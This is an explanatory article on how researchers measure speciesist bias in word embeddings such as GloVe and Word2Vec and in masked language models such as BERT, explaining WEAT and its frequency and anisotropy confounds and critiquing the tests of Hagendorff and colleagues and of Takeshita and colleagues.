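# Speciesist bias in word embeddings and masked language models

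## Word embeddings, masked language models and speciesist bias: the concepts needed

Speciesist bias in a language model is a pattern in its training data, internal vectors or output that ranks animals by species in a way researchers judge unfair. In 2022, three research groups reported such patterns in models trained on ordinary English. One group, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2022), studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, in *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models*. They compared BERT's probabilities for the blank in sentences such as "It is a chicken which is ___" with those for "She is a chicken who is ___", and listed the words whose probability differed most. For "chicken", "slaughtered" topped the list of words that were more probable in the "it" sentences, but it was not in the top five for "dog" or "cat".

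People slaughter chickens by the billion and, in most countries, do not slaughter dogs, so a model of English that missed the connection between chickens and slaughter would be a worse model. The associations these models learn could reflect a low opinion of some animals that runs through the way people write, plain facts about farming, or something else, such as double meanings and insults that people aim at each other. Which explanation is right depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

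### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. It builds on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the word "ongchoi" in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. A reader who has never met the word, but sees it described as sauteed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts. The word "chicken" appears in them too. Its embedding is derived only from the contexts in which the word appears, and a recipe counts as much as a story set in a farmyard.

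The two embeddings that matter most here are Word2Vec and GloVe. Word2Vec goes back to *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov and Corrado, 2013), which reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, every word starts with a vector of random numbers. The program then goes through the training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns, and processes each word with a few words on either side. For the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it shifts the vector for "apricot" a little towards the vector for "jam". It also shifts "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random from the vocabulary, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that share neighbours have vectors that point in similar directions. GloVe starts instead from counts of which words occur near each other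 across the whole corpus. Both methods produce one fixed vector per word, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers.

Using only one vector per word causes problems with animal names. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) pointed out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that embeddings of this type combine all uses of a word. "Chicken" has the same vector whether it means the bird, the meat or a coward, and if the software ignores capital letters, "turkey" has the same vector for the bird and the country.

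To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors, because common words tend to have longer vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that counts how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each of three other words in Wikipedia. "Cherry" has the counts 442, 8 and 2; "digital" has 5, 1,683 and 1,670; "information" has 5, 3,982 and 3,325. The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" it is 0.018.

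A high cosine similarity between two word vectors means that the words appear in similar contexts, but doesn't show why. For example, a pamphlet against slaughterhouses and a butcher's price list can both move the vector for "pig" closer to the vectors for words about killing and meat.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A single cosine is also hard to read. If "pig" and "ugly" have a cosine of 0.4, is that a lot? Caliskan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing differences. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which they published in *Science* in 2017, takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and two opposed sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w first gets a score, its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

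s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d is then the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose X is "dog" and "cat", Y is "pig" and "cow", A is "gentle" and "clever", and B is "ugly" and "dirty". The numbers in this table are invented.

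| Word | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| pig | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| cow | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

The companion animals average 0.08 and the farmed animals −0.10, a difference of 0.18. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.107, so d is about 1.68. This looks like a very large effect, because d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

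A d of 1.68 is less impressive than it looks. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.68, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the difference. d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and it reveals very little about how far apart they are. Adding 0.3 to all four scores would not change d either, although "pig" would then be closer to "gentle" and "clever" than to "ugly" and "dirty". A large d in favour of dogs therefore does not rule out positive associations for pigs.

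To test whether a difference could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues reshuffle the target words into new groups and calculate how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation gives a probability of one in six, well above the usual threshold of one in twenty. Short word lists can therefore produce a large d but almost no evidence against chance. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against reading these effect sizes like those of psychology experiments, because the "subjects" in the test are words, not people.

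### Filling in a blank

BERT is a different kind of model, called a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides.

The prediction is a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, set out the steps. The model turns the sentence into one vector per position and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other positions. It then compares the final vector at the blank with a vector for each vocabulary item, which gives each item a score u. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

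p(word i) = exp(u_i) / sum of exp(u_j) over the whole vocabulary

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. If BERT spread them evenly, each token would get about 0.00003, a useful baseline for judging the very small numbers in this literature. During training, the program hides a word and adjusts the model to give that word a higher probability next time.

BERT's vectors change with context because of this mixing. BERT also starts with one stored vector for each token, but by the last layer "chicken" has a different vector in "roast chicken with rice" than in "the chicken pecked at the gate". GloVe gives the word the same vector in both. BERT's vectors should therefore handle double meanings better, but a researcher has to choose a sentence in which to test each word, and the sentence affects the result.

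Both kinds of model are old by the standards of 2026. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Llama 3, itself no longer new, has 405 billion. Jurafsky and Martin also note that masked models generally do not produce running text. The words BERT puts in a blank are evidence of patterns in English writing and of how a model learns them, but only indirect evidence of what a chatbot will write.

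### What counts as speciesism

In *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer describes speciesism as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Under this definition, a person who dotes on dogs and eats pigs is speciesist for ranking humans above both, but not for treating dogs better than pigs. The philosophers Horta and Albersmeier define speciesism more broadly, as any unjustified "comparatively worse consideration or treatment" of beings outside a particular species, which can also include favouring dogs over pigs. Takeshita and colleagues adopted this broader definition in 2022.

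In *Speciesism in everyday language*, the psychologists Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) distinguish anthropocentric speciesism, which values humans over other animals, from companion animal speciesism, which values pets over other animals. A person can hold either view without the other. The second is easier to argue against, because a defender of human priority can point to differences between humans and pigs that are much harder to find between dogs and pigs. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), including Singer, mostly compared farmed animals with companion animals. One reason they gave was that there is broad agreement on the rights of all humans but no similar agreement on the rights of animals.

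The word "unjustified" in a definition of speciesism makes speciesism hard to measure. Cosine similarity cannot show that a preference is unjustified, and philosophers dispute which preferences are. Leach and colleagues omit the word and define speciesism as disadvantageous treatment, consideration or assignment of moral standing on the basis of species. Under this definition, a reader who thinks that humans rightly matter more could accept all of a study's measurements and agree that it found speciesism, but deny that it found anything morally wrong.

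"Bias" also has more than one meaning. Hagendorff and colleagues distinguish inductive bias, the assumptions that every learning program needs to generalise from limited examples, from bias in the sense of unfairness, and they use the word in the second sense. Caliskan and colleagues start from the statistical associations that a model learns, which may be morally neutral, as with flowers and insects, problematic, as with race, or accurate, as with the share of women in an occupation. Predicting "slaughtered" after "chicken" is arguably accurate in this way. Hagendorff and colleagues concede in general terms that such models mostly capture views and practices that a large majority share, but they argue that software should not reproduce them.

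Takeshita and colleagues class the harm at issue as representational, meaning that it comes from depicting a group as inferior rather than from denying it a good or a service. Chickens do not use language models, so a model cannot work poorly for them as a speech recogniser can for some speakers.

### Speciesist language, insults and uses

Speciesist language is wording that treats animals as objects or inferiors. Most of the standard examples come from the writer Joan Dunayer. Some are grammatical, such as calling an animal "it" or "something", or using "which" or "that" where a person would get "who". Others are industry words such as "harvest", "package" and "process", which in Dunayer's view hide the cruelty of slaughter. Others are insults, such as calling a woman a "dog", which Dunayer takes to insult women indirectly and dogs directly.

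These examples suggest that a model might learn two kinds of association. A pejorative association links an animal's name to insulting or negative words, such as "ugly". An instrumental association links the name to words for how people use the animal, such as "slaughtered" or "harvested". The two probably have different origins. Farming practice is enough to explain why "chicken" goes with "slaughtered", but it doesn't explain why "pig" goes with "ugly", and some of the abuse around the word "pig" comes from sentences about people. The objections to them also differ. "Harvested" is both instrumental and a euphemism, while "slaughtered" is instrumental but blunt, so someone who shares Dunayer's worry about hidden cruelty might prefer that a model use "slaughtered".

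### The first test, in 2021

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki reported the earliest of these experiments in a short Japanese conference paper from March 2021, *英語の言語モデルに内在する種差別的バイアスの分析* (roughly, "An analysis of speciesist bias in English language models"). They took six animal names that match the categories of American meat statistics: cow, cattle, pig, chicken, sheep and turkey. They put each name into two human sentences, with "she" or "he" and "who", and six object sentences, with "it", "this" or "that" and "which" or "that". Then they averaged the probabilities of words for the blank and ranked the words by how much their average fell from the object sentences to the human ones.

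With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on a larger corpus, the fifteen words whose probability fell most from the object sentences to the human ones included "dried", "processed", "peeled", "harvested", "packaged" and "slaughtered". The probability of "slaughtered" fell from about 0.0113 to 0.00009, a factor of nearly 130. "Dried" came first because its probability fell by a factor of about 400, although "slaughtered" was more than fifty times as likely to fill the blank. Like the BERT result for "chicken", this list ranks words by how much their probability changed rather than by how likely they were.

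The same fifteen words included "foundational", "measurable" and "achievable", which have nothing to do with animals. They seem to come from the sentence frame, since "this is a … which is measurable" is ordinary English for many nouns. For BERT, the list had no meat words at all and contained stray letters and nouns like "fact" and "possibility". "Slaughtered" appeared for BERT a year later, but the later experiment used a version of the model that distinguishes capital letters, filtered the words, and made a separate list for each animal. It is unclear which of these changes mattered, but the result is sensitive to the set-up.

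A second experiment took the ten most likely words for "A pig is ___" and for the same sentence about other farmed animals, put them into "A person is ___", and ran Google's sentiment software on the results. At least half of the sentences were rated negative, and of the 60 sentences per model, only seven were rated positive for BERT and five for RoBERTa. The experiment did not run the same test for dogs or people, so the figures cannot show that the models describe farmed animals more negatively than other animals or people. Switching to "person" also makes the two kinds of association harder to separate, because a word that describes how an animal is used can sound dreadful when applied to a person.

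The paper puts an asterisk in the Japanese word for "chicken" where it quotes the word as an insult, in case a future language model learns from the text.

Three larger studies followed in 2022. Hagendorff and colleagues tested word embeddings, image classifiers and text generators. They described their paper as the first on speciesist bias, apparently unaware of the earlier Japanese paper. Leach and colleagues used embeddings to study English itself, in sources ranging from telephone calls to Wikipedia. Takeshita and colleagues extended their templates to 46 animal names and four masked language models.

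## The 2017 association test: insects, flowers and human groups

Caliskan and colleagues modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Greenwald and colleagues began with flowers and insects because they wanted a bias that almost everyone shares and nobody worries about. With 32 participants, they found an effect size of 1.35.

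For the machine version, Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of reaction time. They used word vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vocabulary had 2.2 million different tokens, each with a vector of 300 numbers. Using existing vectors left the researchers fewer choices to make, and other developers were already building software with them.

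The word lists came from the 1998 study. They included 25 flowers, such as "tulip" and "daisy", and 25 insects, such as "bee" and "maggot" (along with "spider" and "centipede", which are not insects). The 25 pleasant words included "love", "gift", "family" and "sunrise", and the 25 unpleasant ones included "filth", "poison", "sickness", "kill" and "vomit". The effect size d was 1.50, and the probability that a random split of the 50 names would produce a larger effect was below one in ten million.

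Caliskan and colleagues then ran the same calculation on human groups. They compared 32 European-American names, such as "Brad" and "Emily", with 32 African-American names, such as "Darnell" and "Latisha", using nearly the same pleasant and unpleasant words. For gender, they compared eight male and eight female names on career words ("salary", "office") and family words ("home", "wedding"). The table shows results for these and two more of their ten tests, along with a repeat on Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News.

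| Comparison | Attribute words | d in people | d in GloVe | p in GloVe | d in Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European-American, African-American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | below 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
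| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | below 10⁻² | −0.08 |

All ten GloVe tests gave significant results in the expected direction, as did nine of the ten Word2Vec tests. The exception was the test on young and old people's names, and Caliskan and colleagues attributed its result to short lists and rare names. The effect size, d, is about as large for insects and flowers as for African-American and European-American names, so it doesn't measure how troubling a result is. The insect test also compares animals with plants, so it doesn't show whether English texts portray some animals more negatively than others.

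### Neutral, problematic or accurate

Caliskan and colleagues divided associations into three classes, placing those about insects and flowers in the morally neutral class and those about race and gender in the problematic one. WEAT uses the same formula for bees as for people's names, so the classification is not part of the test. The researchers took the neutral class from Greenwald and colleagues, who had judged that the insect bias raised no social concern. An earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), is more explicit. It defines prejudice as a bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences", and adds that views of what counts as prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. The draft gives the example of the stigma attached to mental illness compared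 with physical illness, and raises the questions of whether this is a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it.

On this account, the insect result is neutral because hardly anyone counts harm to insects as a negative consequence. A reader who does count it could call the result problematic while accepting the same measurements. Researchers who later tested farmed animals did roughly this for pigs and chickens.

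Some of the insect test's effect size of 1.50 may also come from facts about how insects and people affect each other, rather than from dislike. Writing about malaria puts "mosquito" near "sickness", and writing about pest control puts "cockroach" near "poison" and "kill". People give each other roses, which probably brings "rose" closer to "gift".

The evidence that some associations are accurate comes from a second method. Caliskan and colleagues took 50 occupation words and measured how much more similar each was, on average, to female words ("she", "daughter") than to male ones. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the word's cosine similarities to all the female and male words. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the scores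 had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 American census.

So vectors learned only from text can closely track a fact about the world. The three classes overlap, though, and gender is in two of them. If "nurse" lies close to "she", that accurately reflects who worked as a nurse in 2015, but it could still do damage in software that ranks job applicants. The 2016 draft contrasts this with using old job advertisements to study whether men or women did the work, where the same association would be useful. The draft therefore questions removing associations from the vectors ("eliminating bias is eliminating information"). Narayanan took the same position in *Biased bots*, Princeton Engineering's announcement of the published paper, where he called for an explicit way of deciding which biases are acceptable.

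A researcher could adapt the occupation test to animals by scoring each animal's name on its closeness to words about slaughter, then comparing the scores with the number of each animal that people kill in a year. A high correlation would suggest that the instrumental associations follow farming practice.

### The choice of words

WEAT results depend heavily on the word lists, especially when the lists are very short. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared "dog" with "cat". "Dog" came out as more male than "cat" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "manly" and "womanly". The effect size d was 2.0, the maximum, both times, although the raw difference behind the second result was only 0.001. When each group has one word, the standard deviation of the two scores is half the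 gap between them, so d is always 2 or −2.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant, with p = 0. They get this value partly because two words can be split in only two ways, and the WEAT formula counts only splits that give a strictly larger difference than the real one. Ties should count too, which would make p = 0.5. The example is a good reason to distrust tiny lists, but it is much weaker evidence against lists of 25 words.

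Less contrived tests give unstable results too. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) scored 320 professions for gender with ten different word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "her" and "his". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the pairs on whether a profession leaned male or female ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the measure. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) traced the sources of such word lists and found that researchers often reuse lists from other contexts, with little guidance on how to choose them.

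For their own study, Caliskan and colleagues took every word list from earlier psychological work, so they could not have picked words to suit the result. They also used several words per concept to reduce the effect of double meanings. "Fly" and "cricket" both have other meanings, for example, but they are two of the 25 words on the insect list.

Neither defence carries over easily to animals. In a list of six farmed animals that includes "chicken", "turkey", "pig" and "cow", most of the words have a second meaning. Using the standard unpleasant words would be worse, because "kill", "sickness", "filth" and "stink" all appear in plain reports about slaughter, swine flu and manure, so the test would mix instrumental associations with pejorative ones. Words that farming doesn't explain, such as "stupid", would make a better test, and a result that held up across several lists would be stronger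 evidence than one large effect size (d).

### How common the words are

Cosine similarity corrects for the longer vectors of common words by dividing by length, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this division causes a problem of its own. Suppose that a word w is equally associated with two attribute words x and y in the training corpus. In a Word2Vec model that fits the corpus perfectly, this means that w · x = w · y. The WEAT score for w is

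cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1 / |w|) × (w · x / |x| − w · y / |y|)

If x is more common than y, then |x| and |y| differ, and the score is generally not zero even when w is equally associated with both words. The attribute words therefore need to be equally common. "Man" and "woman" roughly are, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that pleasant and unpleasant words are not guaranteed to be. Real models don't fit their corpus perfectly, so the proof doesn't establish how large the error is in practice.

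Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested for the error by randomly shuffling the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion of them, and training new vectors on the shuffled text. In that text, "nurse" is as common as before but no longer tends to appear near "she", so a sound measure should show no gender bias. Instead, common words were scored as male with both GloVe and Word2Vec, and rare words were scored as female with GloVe. This is probably because male words are more common. "He" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia, and "she" appears 3.5 million times.

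The effect can be large enough to reverse a result. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted sentences containing "he" until only about 10,000 uses were left. In GloVe vectors trained on the remaining text, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". GloVe had moved common words towards the more common attribute word and rare words towards the rarer one. Tests with "rich" and "poor", and with "African" and "European", showed a similar shift.

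This is a serious concern for animal names because the error probably favours the hypothesis. "Dog" is likely to be more common than "pig" or "hen" in most English text, and "love", "family" and "health" are surely more common than "filth", "stink" and "vomit". GloVe might therefore place "dog" nearer the pleasant words even if the text contained nothing unkind about pigs. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the two sets balance. A researcher could also repeat the animal test on shuffled text, where any remaining gap between dogs and pigs would have to come from frequency.

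Word frequency alone is unlikely to explain how the 2017 test put 50 occupations in nearly the right order by their share of women. "Nurse" and "teacher", for example, are no rarer than "machinist".

### Other ways to measure closeness

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with a measure called the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes pairs such as "man" and "woman", finds the main direction in which their vectors differ, and computes the inner product of that direction and the target word's vector, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. Using RIPA, they found that Word2Vec exaggerated the gender of stereotyped words such as "nurse" but did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the training corpus. If Word2Vec also exaggerated stereotypes about species, the vectors could overstate the bias in the text.

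However, RIPA needs paired words, such as "clever" and "stupid", and "slaughtered" has no natural opposite. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that the choice of pairs can change the scores considerably, and in the test on professions RIPA's agreement across pairs was only 0.42. Valentini and colleagues found the frequency problem with straight-line distance as well as with cosine, so changing the measure of closeness does not remove it either.

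They had more success with a simpler measure, which compares, on a logarithmic scale, how often a word appears near one set of attribute words with how often it appears near the other. On shuffled text it showed no clear link with frequency, only a slight lean towards male. It misses synonyms and is noisy for rare words. For animals it would be easy to interpret, as a count of how often "pig" occurs within ten words of "ugly", though it would still include sentences that call a person a pig.

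The most recent objection is that vectors bunch together in many models, whereas cosine works well when they spread out evenly in all directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors and found 0.19 for GloVe, 0.06 for Word2Vec, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They subtracted the average vector, rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction, and reran the ten tests from 2017 on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

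With GloVe, the effect size for flowers and insects barely changed, from 1.17 to 1.18. The starting value is lower than in the 2017 study because Ono and colleagues used a smaller set of GloVe vectors. For male and female names with career and family, the effect size fell from 1.72 to 1.63. For 32 European-American and 32 African-American names, it fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant. In two tests on shorter lists of such names, it fell from 1.32 to 0.81 and stayed significant. With GPT-2, the effect size for instruments and weapons changed sign, from −0.87 to 1.05.

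Ono and colleagues say this neither invalidates earlier findings nor shows that models are less biased than people thought, because the correction raised some effects and lowered others. They recommend reporting results with and without the correction. For animal names, the problem looks moderate with GloVe and Word2Vec and severe with cosines taken from BERT. Takeshita and colleagues avoided it by comparing the probabilities BERT assigns to words that could fill a blank.

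The best defence of the 2017 study is probably that its results agree with evidence from outside the vectors: reaction times, labour statistics and census records. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) says that social measures built from embeddings need this kind of agreement, stability under small changes, and evidence that a score does more than track the topic of a text. The topic check is the hardest to pass for farmed animals, because so much of what people write about pigs is about farming and food. One way to run it is to put "barn", "tractor" and "fodder" through the association test. If they were as close to the unpleasant words as "pig" is, the topic of farming could explain the score without any low opinion of pigs.

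## Farmed and companion animals in GloVe and Word2Vec (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2022)

Hagendorff and colleagues extended this work from insects to farmed animals. Instead of WEAT, they used three simpler comparisons of cosine similarities. They presented the results as charts and gave no cosines, effect sizes or p-values in the text.

| Test | Vectors | Words compared | Attribute words | Reported result |
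|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 7 farmed, 3 companion and 3 other animals | Pairs such as "cute" and "ugly" | Farmed animals mostly nearer the negative words |
| Minds | GloVe, 50 numbers per word | "Animal" and "human" | 13 nouns and 11 adjectives about mind and intelligence | Patterns that indicate denial of animal minds |
| Adjectives | Word2Vec, from Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter | 6 human, 6 non-farmed and 6 farmed words | 20 positive adjectives | Humans nearest, then non-farmed animals, then farmed animals |

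### Cute or ugly

For the test with opposites, the farmed animals were "hog", "pig", "cow", "calf", "chicken", "goat" and "sheep". The companion animals were "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", and a third group contained "mouse", "parrot" and "deer". The pairs included cute/ugly, love/hate, she/it and facility/home. Hagendorff and colleagues give no formula, but they label the chart as cosine similarity, so they presumably compared each animal's cosine similarity to "cute" with its similarity to "ugly", and did the same for the other pairs.

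Hagendorff and colleagues report that in GloVe and Word2Vec, the names of farmed animals are mostly closer to words like "ugly", "primitive" and "hate". The words for dogs, cats and parrots are closer to "cute" and "love", and also to words associated with personhood and domesticity, presumably "she" and "home".

In the preprint, both companion and non-companion species have positive associations. The journal version limits the second group to "some non-companion species", although the word lists are the same. If "some" is meant strictly, at least one of the mouse, the parrot and the deer did not have positive associations. The division might then be between animals that people find appealing and animals that they don't, which is not quite the same as the division between companion and farmed animals.

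The pairs also measure different things. Cute/ugly and love/hate measure pejorative associations, while facility/home measures where animals live, and most pigs do live in facilities while most pet dogs live in homes. Hagendorff and colleagues would not accept accuracy as a defence, because they want models to reflect "the world as it should be". But a vector for "pig" that lies near "facility" is evidence of how people keep pigs, not necessarily of what they think of them. She/it relates to the grammar that Dunayer criticises, but "cow" usually means a female and "hog" often means a castrated male, so sex could account for some of the differences.

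Even "cute" and "ugly" are an odd pair, because the usual opposite of "ugly" is "beautiful". People say "cute" mostly of things that are small or young, which favors a rabbit over a cow. With only one word at each end, the choice of word matters a lot, as it did when Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat". Repeating the animal test with "beautiful", "pretty" and "sweet" in place of "cute" would be an easy way to check whether the result is stable.

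Another problem is the size of the vectors. GloVe's developers published vectors of 50, 100, 200 and 300 numbers for this corpus, and Hagendorff and colleagues used the smallest. If two vectors of n numbers point in random directions, their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about

1 / √n

This is about 0.14 for 50 numbers and 0.06 for 300. A gap of 0.1 between two animals would be well within the noise for random vectors of 50 numbers, but not for those of 300. Real word vectors are not random, so this comparison is only a rough guide. But using the 300-number vectors would have taken no extra work, and agreement between the two sizes would have made the result more convincing.

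### Do the vectors deny that animals have minds?

Hagendorff and colleagues based their test about minds on psychological research in which people were more reluctant to harm animals they thought had minds, and in which denying those minds reduced guilt. To look for the same pattern in text, they compared "animal" and "human" with nouns such as "machine", "instincts", "emotions", "language" and "reason", and with adjectives such as "dumb", "foolish", "clever" and "gifted". They also used the pairs simple/complex and bad/good.

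Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the training text reflects patterns that "indicate mind denial in animals". The journal version words the claim more strongly than the preprint, though both rely on the same test. The preprint states that word vectors seem to perpetuate "mind denial", which the journal version changes to the false belief that animals do not have minds.

Cosine similarity is badly suited to detecting denials, because a denial puts the same words together as an assertion does. "Animals have minds" and "animals do not have minds" both place "animal" near "mind". Many essays arguing that animals are mindless could therefore bring the vectors for "animal" and "mind" closer together, and a low cosine may only mean that people seldom discuss the subject.

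"Human" is also a strange word to compare with "animal". In English it is an adjective as often as a noun, and it appears in stock phrases such as "the human mind", "human reason" and "human language". A psychologist can write "the human mind" a hundred times in a textbook without denying that pigs have minds. "Animal" has stock phrases too, such as "animal instincts". Using "person" instead of "human" would remove some of this difficulty, but writing about minds would still be mostly about people.

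The adjectives are also open to doubt, because calling someone "stupid" or "foolish" implies that they have a mind. Closeness to these words would therefore suggest a low opinion of animals' intelligence rather than a belief that they have none. "Dumb" can also mean unable to speak, as in the phrase "dumb animals".

Finally, the psychological research behind the test is largely about animals that people eat, but the test includes none of them. The word "animal" covers sponges as well as chimpanzees. A better test would compare "pig" with "dog" on several lists of words about intelligence, because pigs and dogs have similar abilities but people treat them very differently. This test is the weakest of the three and supports only the modest conclusion that English writers discuss minds more in connection with humans.

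### Twenty positive adjectives

The Word2Vec test is better than the GloVe test. Hagendorff and colleagues calculated the mean similarity of three groups of words to twenty positive adjectives. The human words were "human", "person", "individual", "child", "man" and "woman". The non-farmed animals were "dog", "cat", "dolphin", "rabbit", "parrot" and "hamster", and the farmed animals were "cow", "pig", "chicken", "cattle", "hog" and "hen". Some of the adjectives describe character or ability, such as "friendly", "brave", "diligent" and "intelligent", while others are general praise, such as "awesome", "lovely" and "remarkable".

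Each group's score is an average of 120 cosines (six words times twenty adjectives), so a single odd word affects it much less than it would affect a test with one word at each end. The order (humans, then non-farmed animals, then farmed animals) was also the same in news, an encyclopedia and social media, even though people write very differently in each.

Hagendorff and colleagues describe the adjectives as suitable for both animals and humans. Some are, such as "friendly" and "brave", but "diligent", "charming", "sensible" and "confident" mostly describe people, and "vivid" describes memories and colours. The human words were therefore almost certain to be more closely associated with the adjectives than the animal words were. The gap between farmed and companion animals is more informative, because people rarely use words like "diligent" for either group.

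The main weakness of the Word2Vec test is that it uses no negative adjectives. Suppose "dog" had a mean cosine of 0.30 with the positive adjectives and also with a list of negative ones such as "vicious", "stupid" and "nasty", while "cow" had 0.20 with both (these numbers are invented). The test would rank dogs above cows, even though the text is no more favourable to dogs. WEAT would give both words a score of zero, because it subtracts the mean cosine with the negative adjectives from the mean cosine with the positive ones. Leach and colleagues avoided this problem by using WEAT to compare humans and animals.

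There is good reason to think that the missing list matters. People write about dogs as individuals, calling them friendly or aggressive, but they write about cattle by the herd or by the tonne, and the word "cattle" has no singular. If the embeddings reflect this difference, "dog" would lie closer than "cattle" to nearly every word for character, flattering or not, and "person" would lie closer still, which is the order that Hagendorff and colleagues found. That order might still be evidence of speciesism, since writing about some animals only in bulk is one way of giving them less consideration, but it would be a different finding from a shortage of praise.

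The choice of animals also favors the hypothesis. The non-farmed group contains four common pets, a talking bird and the dolphin, but no rats, snakes, hyenas or vultures. Readers can't tell from this list whether the farmed animals scored low because people farm them or because the others are unusually popular. If "rat" and "vulture" scored below "cow", farming would seem to explain much less of the difference.

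The lists also changed between tests. The farmed animals in the GloVe test include "calf", "goat" and "sheep", but the Word2Vec test has "cattle" and "hen" instead. "Mouse" and "deer" were also dropped from the Word2Vec test, and "dolphin" and "hamster" were added. The paper doesn't explain these changes. There may be a good reason for them, but without ready-made lists like those Caliskan and colleagues used, Hagendorff and colleagues cannot rule out the suspicion that they chose words to suit the result.

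The six words for farmed animals refer to only three kinds of animal: "cow" and "cattle", "pig" and "hog", and "chicken" and "hen". Near-synonyms tend to have similar vectors, so the second name for each animal adds little independent evidence.

### What a significance test could have shown

The paper describes no significance test, although the Word2Vec design was large enough for one. Twelve animal words can be divided into two labelled groups of six in 924 ways. If every non-farmed word scored higher than every farmed word, the probability of that split by chance would be 1/924, or about 0.001. Counting each animal only once leaves six non-farmed animals and three farmed ones, which can be divided in 84 ways. The smallest possible probability is then 1/84, or about 0.012, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

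But the paper reports group averages, which could hide a lot of overlap. A single low score for "hog" could pull down the farmed average while "hen" scored as high as "parrot". Averages alone are also weak evidence of a pattern, because three groups fall into any particular order one time in six by chance. Finding the predicted order in all three corpora is stronger evidence, but the corpora are not independent. They use the same language, and a quirk in the word list, such as a double meaning or a difference in how common the words are, would affect all three. The probability of a chance match in all three would be 1 in 216 only if they were independent.

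Hagendorff later worked with Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues on *Speciesism in AI* (2025), which tested language models on 1,003 items and also used established psychological measures.

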